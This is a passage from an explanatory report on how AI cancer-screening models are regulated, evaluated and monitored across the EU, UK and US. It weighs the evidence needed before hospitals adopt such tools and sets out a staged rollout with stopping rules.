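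The EU's AI Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" systems. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the device makers' trade association, MedTech Europe, said it had asked for a single set of rules under device law instead, but that the May 2026 agreement exempted industrial AI and not medical technology. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the deal the same way in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

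The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act. It moved the deadline for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text lets the Commission limit individual duties where device law already protects patients equally well. The rules could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

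The rules may apply earlier to a public screening programme. The AI Act's requirements for a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A model that decides who is invited to screening might qualify, although a lawyer could argue that an invitation is not an eligibility decision.

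Great Britain has its own device law and regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which still accepts many devices approved under the EU system.

### Adopting a tool in a screening programme

In the UK, ministers decide which national screening programmes to run, on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee. According to Cancer Research UK's *How are cancer screening programmes decided in the UK* (2025), the committee has advised on more than 100 conditions. Its *Criteria for a population screening programme* (2022) lists 20 criteria. The eleventh, which is the hardest for a new tool to meet, requires high-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces deaths or illness. A fall in late-stage cancers might count as less illness, but the committee does not say whether it does.

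The other criteria cover the whole programme, including treatment, cost and staffing. The committee also wants to know how scores are distributed in the target population and wants an agreed cut-off. The London mammography software would have failed that test at first, because its old cut-off led to almost twice as many women being recalled as expected.

A pancreatic model would scan only a small group, so its developers would probably apply under the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* (2022). These seven criteria do not mention randomised trials. Even so, they would be difficult for current records models to meet:

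- The test must be accurate in the population where the programme will use it, so results from American or Danish records would not be enough.
- Early treatment must lead to better outcomes than usual care. For patients whom a records model flags, nobody has shown this.
- The rules for selecting people must be inclusive. Prism's developers left out most patients with pancreatic cancer because their records were too thin.

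The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* (2013, last updated in 2022) explains the difference. Trials may be impossible or unethical in some high-risk groups, but the committee still expects them where they are feasible. A trial of about 2,050 flagged people in each group, the size estimated earlier for Prism, looks feasible. The four nations' chief medical officers have asked the committee to review the targeted criteria regularly, because an easier standard could let too many targeted programmes take too much of the money and staff.

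In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force grades each service by the size and certainty of its net health benefit. Most private insurers must cover services graded A or B without charging the patient. In its 2021 advice on lung cancer, the Task Force considered risk models but kept its rule on age and smoking. It found too little evidence that choosing people by a model would improve their outcomes in ordinary primary care. The British committee recommended targeted lung screening a year later, and England selects people with two risk models. Both panels accepted that the scan saves lives, but they differed on whether a better way of choosing people needs its own proof.

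NICE has the different job of judging whether a technology is worth its cost to the NHS. It can also recommend a product for a limited period while hospitals collect more evidence, which suits AI tools better than a single yes-or-no decision.

The table compares what each body expects for a model that selects people for a scan.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in the US | FDA, unless the software is exempt | Accuracy and calibration on independent data |
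| Sale in the EU | Notified body | Accuracy in the intended patients; AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| UK screening programme | Ministers, advised by the screening committee | Fewer deaths or less illness, from trials where feasible |
| US recommendation | Preventive Services Task Force | Net benefit to health |
| Use in one hospital | The hospital | Whatever it chooses to ask for |

### A hospital that builds its own model

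Suppose a hospital trains a pancreatic cancer model on its own records, runs it on 100,000 patients aged 40 or over, and offers an MRI scan to those the model flags. The hospital is not selling the model, so most of the first two rows of the table do not apply.

In the EU, hospitals may make devices for their own patients without approval from a notified body. The hospital must meet general safety requirements, publish a declaration and explain why no product on the market would serve its patients as well. A screening model made this way would also be exempt from the AI Act's rules for high-risk devices, according to a table in the European Commission's guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), as the law firm Hogan Lovells shows. A commercial model with the same code and cut-off would have to follow those rules.

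In the United States, the four FDA conditions depend on what software does, regardless of who wrote it, so an opaque model could be a device. In practice, the FDA has concentrated on companies that sell software. In England, a clinician must assess the safety risks of new software before an NHS hospital uses it, but the assessment does not require evidence that patients will benefit. No screening committee has to approve the project either, because the hospital is not running a national programme.

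That leaves the decision to the hospital, which cannot collect enough evidence by itself. Among 100,000 patients, about 54 would develop pancreatic cancer each year. A model that performed like Prism at its 99.5% cut-off would flag about nine of them, along with 500 people without the cancer. After a year of silent deployment, the hospital could only estimate sensitivity as between 8% and 29%. It would know quite accurately how many scans to expect, but not whether the model was any better than a simple rule.

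A hospital that buys a tool still faces the same decision. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun using Clairity Breast, and patients can ask for a score at a routine mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. By authorising the tool, the FDA accepted that the score was accurate enough to sell, but it left open what a doctor should do for a woman with a score of 4%.

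### What the checklists can tell a hospital

Hospitals without their own evidence have to rely on published studies. Researchers have written checklists, each for a different study design, to make those studies easier to judge.

| Checklist | Type of study | What it asks authors or reviewers to cover |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Who was in the data, how the cut-off was chosen, calibration, results by subgroup, access to code |
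| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of such a study by a reader | Whether the patients, inputs, outcomes or analysis could bias the result |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy against a definitive test | Version of the software, source of the data, how the test set was kept separate |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | How staff used the tool, when they overruled it, errors and safety problems |
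| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Exact version, handling of poor input data, how people and software worked together |

TRIPOD+AI applies to most of the models that use health records. A paper on CATCH-FM that followed it would state how the researchers chose their controls, which readers need to know to interpret the model's PPV. STARD-AI suits tools such as PANDA, which look for a tumour that is already there. DECIDE-AI covers early live tests such as PRO-TECT, Kaiser Permanente's 126-person study.

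Four of the five concern reporting, so a study can satisfy every item, with a full calibration plot and public code, and still describe a useless model with an AUROC of 0.55. Readers use the fifth, PROBAST+AI, to judge whether a result can be trusted. They would probably rate CATCH-FM's case-control test as having a high risk of bias because of how the group chose controls. But a low risk of bias means only that the model's true accuracy is probably close to the published figure, which may be too low for the purpose. NHS-Galleri was a large, carefully reported trial, but it missed its main goal.

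Hospitals can still use the checklists to exclude any pre-screening model whose developers have not reported sensitivity at a strict cut-off, calibration in an outside population and the length of the exclusion window. Many of the models described earlier would fail on at least one of these.

### How much proof is enough?

Supporters of using these models now point to the harm of waiting. The UKCTOCS trial took 16 years to show that ovarian cancer screening did not reduce deaths. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients within a few years of diagnosis, and a model that reads existing records costs almost nothing to run. *Position* also lists a lack of public acceptance as an obstacle to screening, which another decade of trials would not remove.

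In a region with a million adults aged 40 or over, Prism at its 99.5% cut-off would flag about 93 people with pancreatic cancer each year. If earlier treatment raised their five-year survival from 12% to 44%, the optimistic assumption used earlier, delaying Prism's use by ten years would mean about 300 fewer five-year survivors. The delay would also avoid about 50,000 false alarms.

Opponents reply that the 300 may not exist, because earlier diagnosis did not reduce deaths in UKCTOCS. The 44% also comes from patients whose tumours doctors found early by other means, so lead time inflates it. The harms, however, are certain. If, to use invented numbers, one in 100 people with a false alarm had an operation for a harmless growth and 3% of those operations were fatal, 15 healthy people would die over ten years. The region's hospitals would also do 5,000 scans a year that they could have used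 for patients with symptoms.

On these figures alone, the programme would be worth running even if there were only a one in ten chance that early treatment works as hoped, since the 30 expected survivors outnumber the 15 deaths. But if the true gain in survival were a quarter of the assumed one, the expected survivors would fall to about 8, and the programme would do more harm than good. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely early treatment is to work, which accuracy studies cannot show. *Position* divides the task into prediction, detection and intervention, and nearly all the published evidence concerns prediction.

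Opponents also argue, independently of these numbers, that programmes are hard to stop. Japan began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood tumour, with a urine test in the mid-1980s. Studies in Quebec and Germany, published in 2002, found that screening detected many more tumours without reducing deaths, and Japan then ended its programme. Researchers could learn this only because other places had not adopted the test and had unscreened children to compare. The UK committee's criteria include a warning to expect public pressure to widen eligibility and screen more often once a programme exists.

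I find no good answer to this in the case for immediate use.

### Approval in stages

In staged approval, a health system first runs the model without acting on its results, then offers scans to some of the people it flags, and expands only if the results hold up. When there are too few scanners for everyone flagged, the hospital can choose whom to scan by lottery, which creates a fair comparison group at little extra cost. NICE used a version of this approach in 2025. It allowed NHS hospitals to use DERM, software that sorts skin lesions in patients already referred with suspected cancer, for three years while they gathered more evidence.

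The stages work only if somebody decides beforehand what to measure and what would stop the programme. Some measures give a signal within days, while others take years.

| What to watch | Time to a signal | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | Days | Reset the cut-off if the ranking still holds |
| Missing or recoded inputs | Days | Pause until the data feed is fixed |
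| Complications, and waiting times for patients with symptoms | Months | Invite fewer people, or halt |
| Cancers found per 100 scans | Months to years | Raise the cut-off, or halt below an agreed floor |
| Cancers in unflagged people, from a registry | One to three years | Retrain, or halt |
| Calibration by age, sex and ethnic group | One to three years | Recalibrate for the group affected |

A change in the flag rate is the quickest warning because the tool flags many people. At the London service where the mammography software recalled 11.3% of women instead of the expected 6.5%, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the expected rate would have gone off after about 240 mammograms. But a steady flag rate does not show that the tool is flagging the right people.

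Counting the cancers among flagged patients can show whether a model's sensitivity has fallen, but slowly. A hospital with 100,000 patients expects about nine such cancers a year. If it agrees to stop using the model when the count is four or lower, chance alone would trigger a halt about once in 22 years, which is tolerable. But if the model's sensitivity halved, the rule would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it each year. A region of a million adults would expect 93 cancers, and a fall to 47 would be very unlikely to be chance. Hospitals that use the same model therefore need to pool their results, and small hospitals should not rely on their own.

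A retrained model is a new model and needs its own silent run. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, within set limits, so that it does not have to apply again for each one. The company behind a commercial tool like Clairity Breast must monitor it. When a hospital builds its own model, the people who decide whether to stop using it are often the ones who built it.
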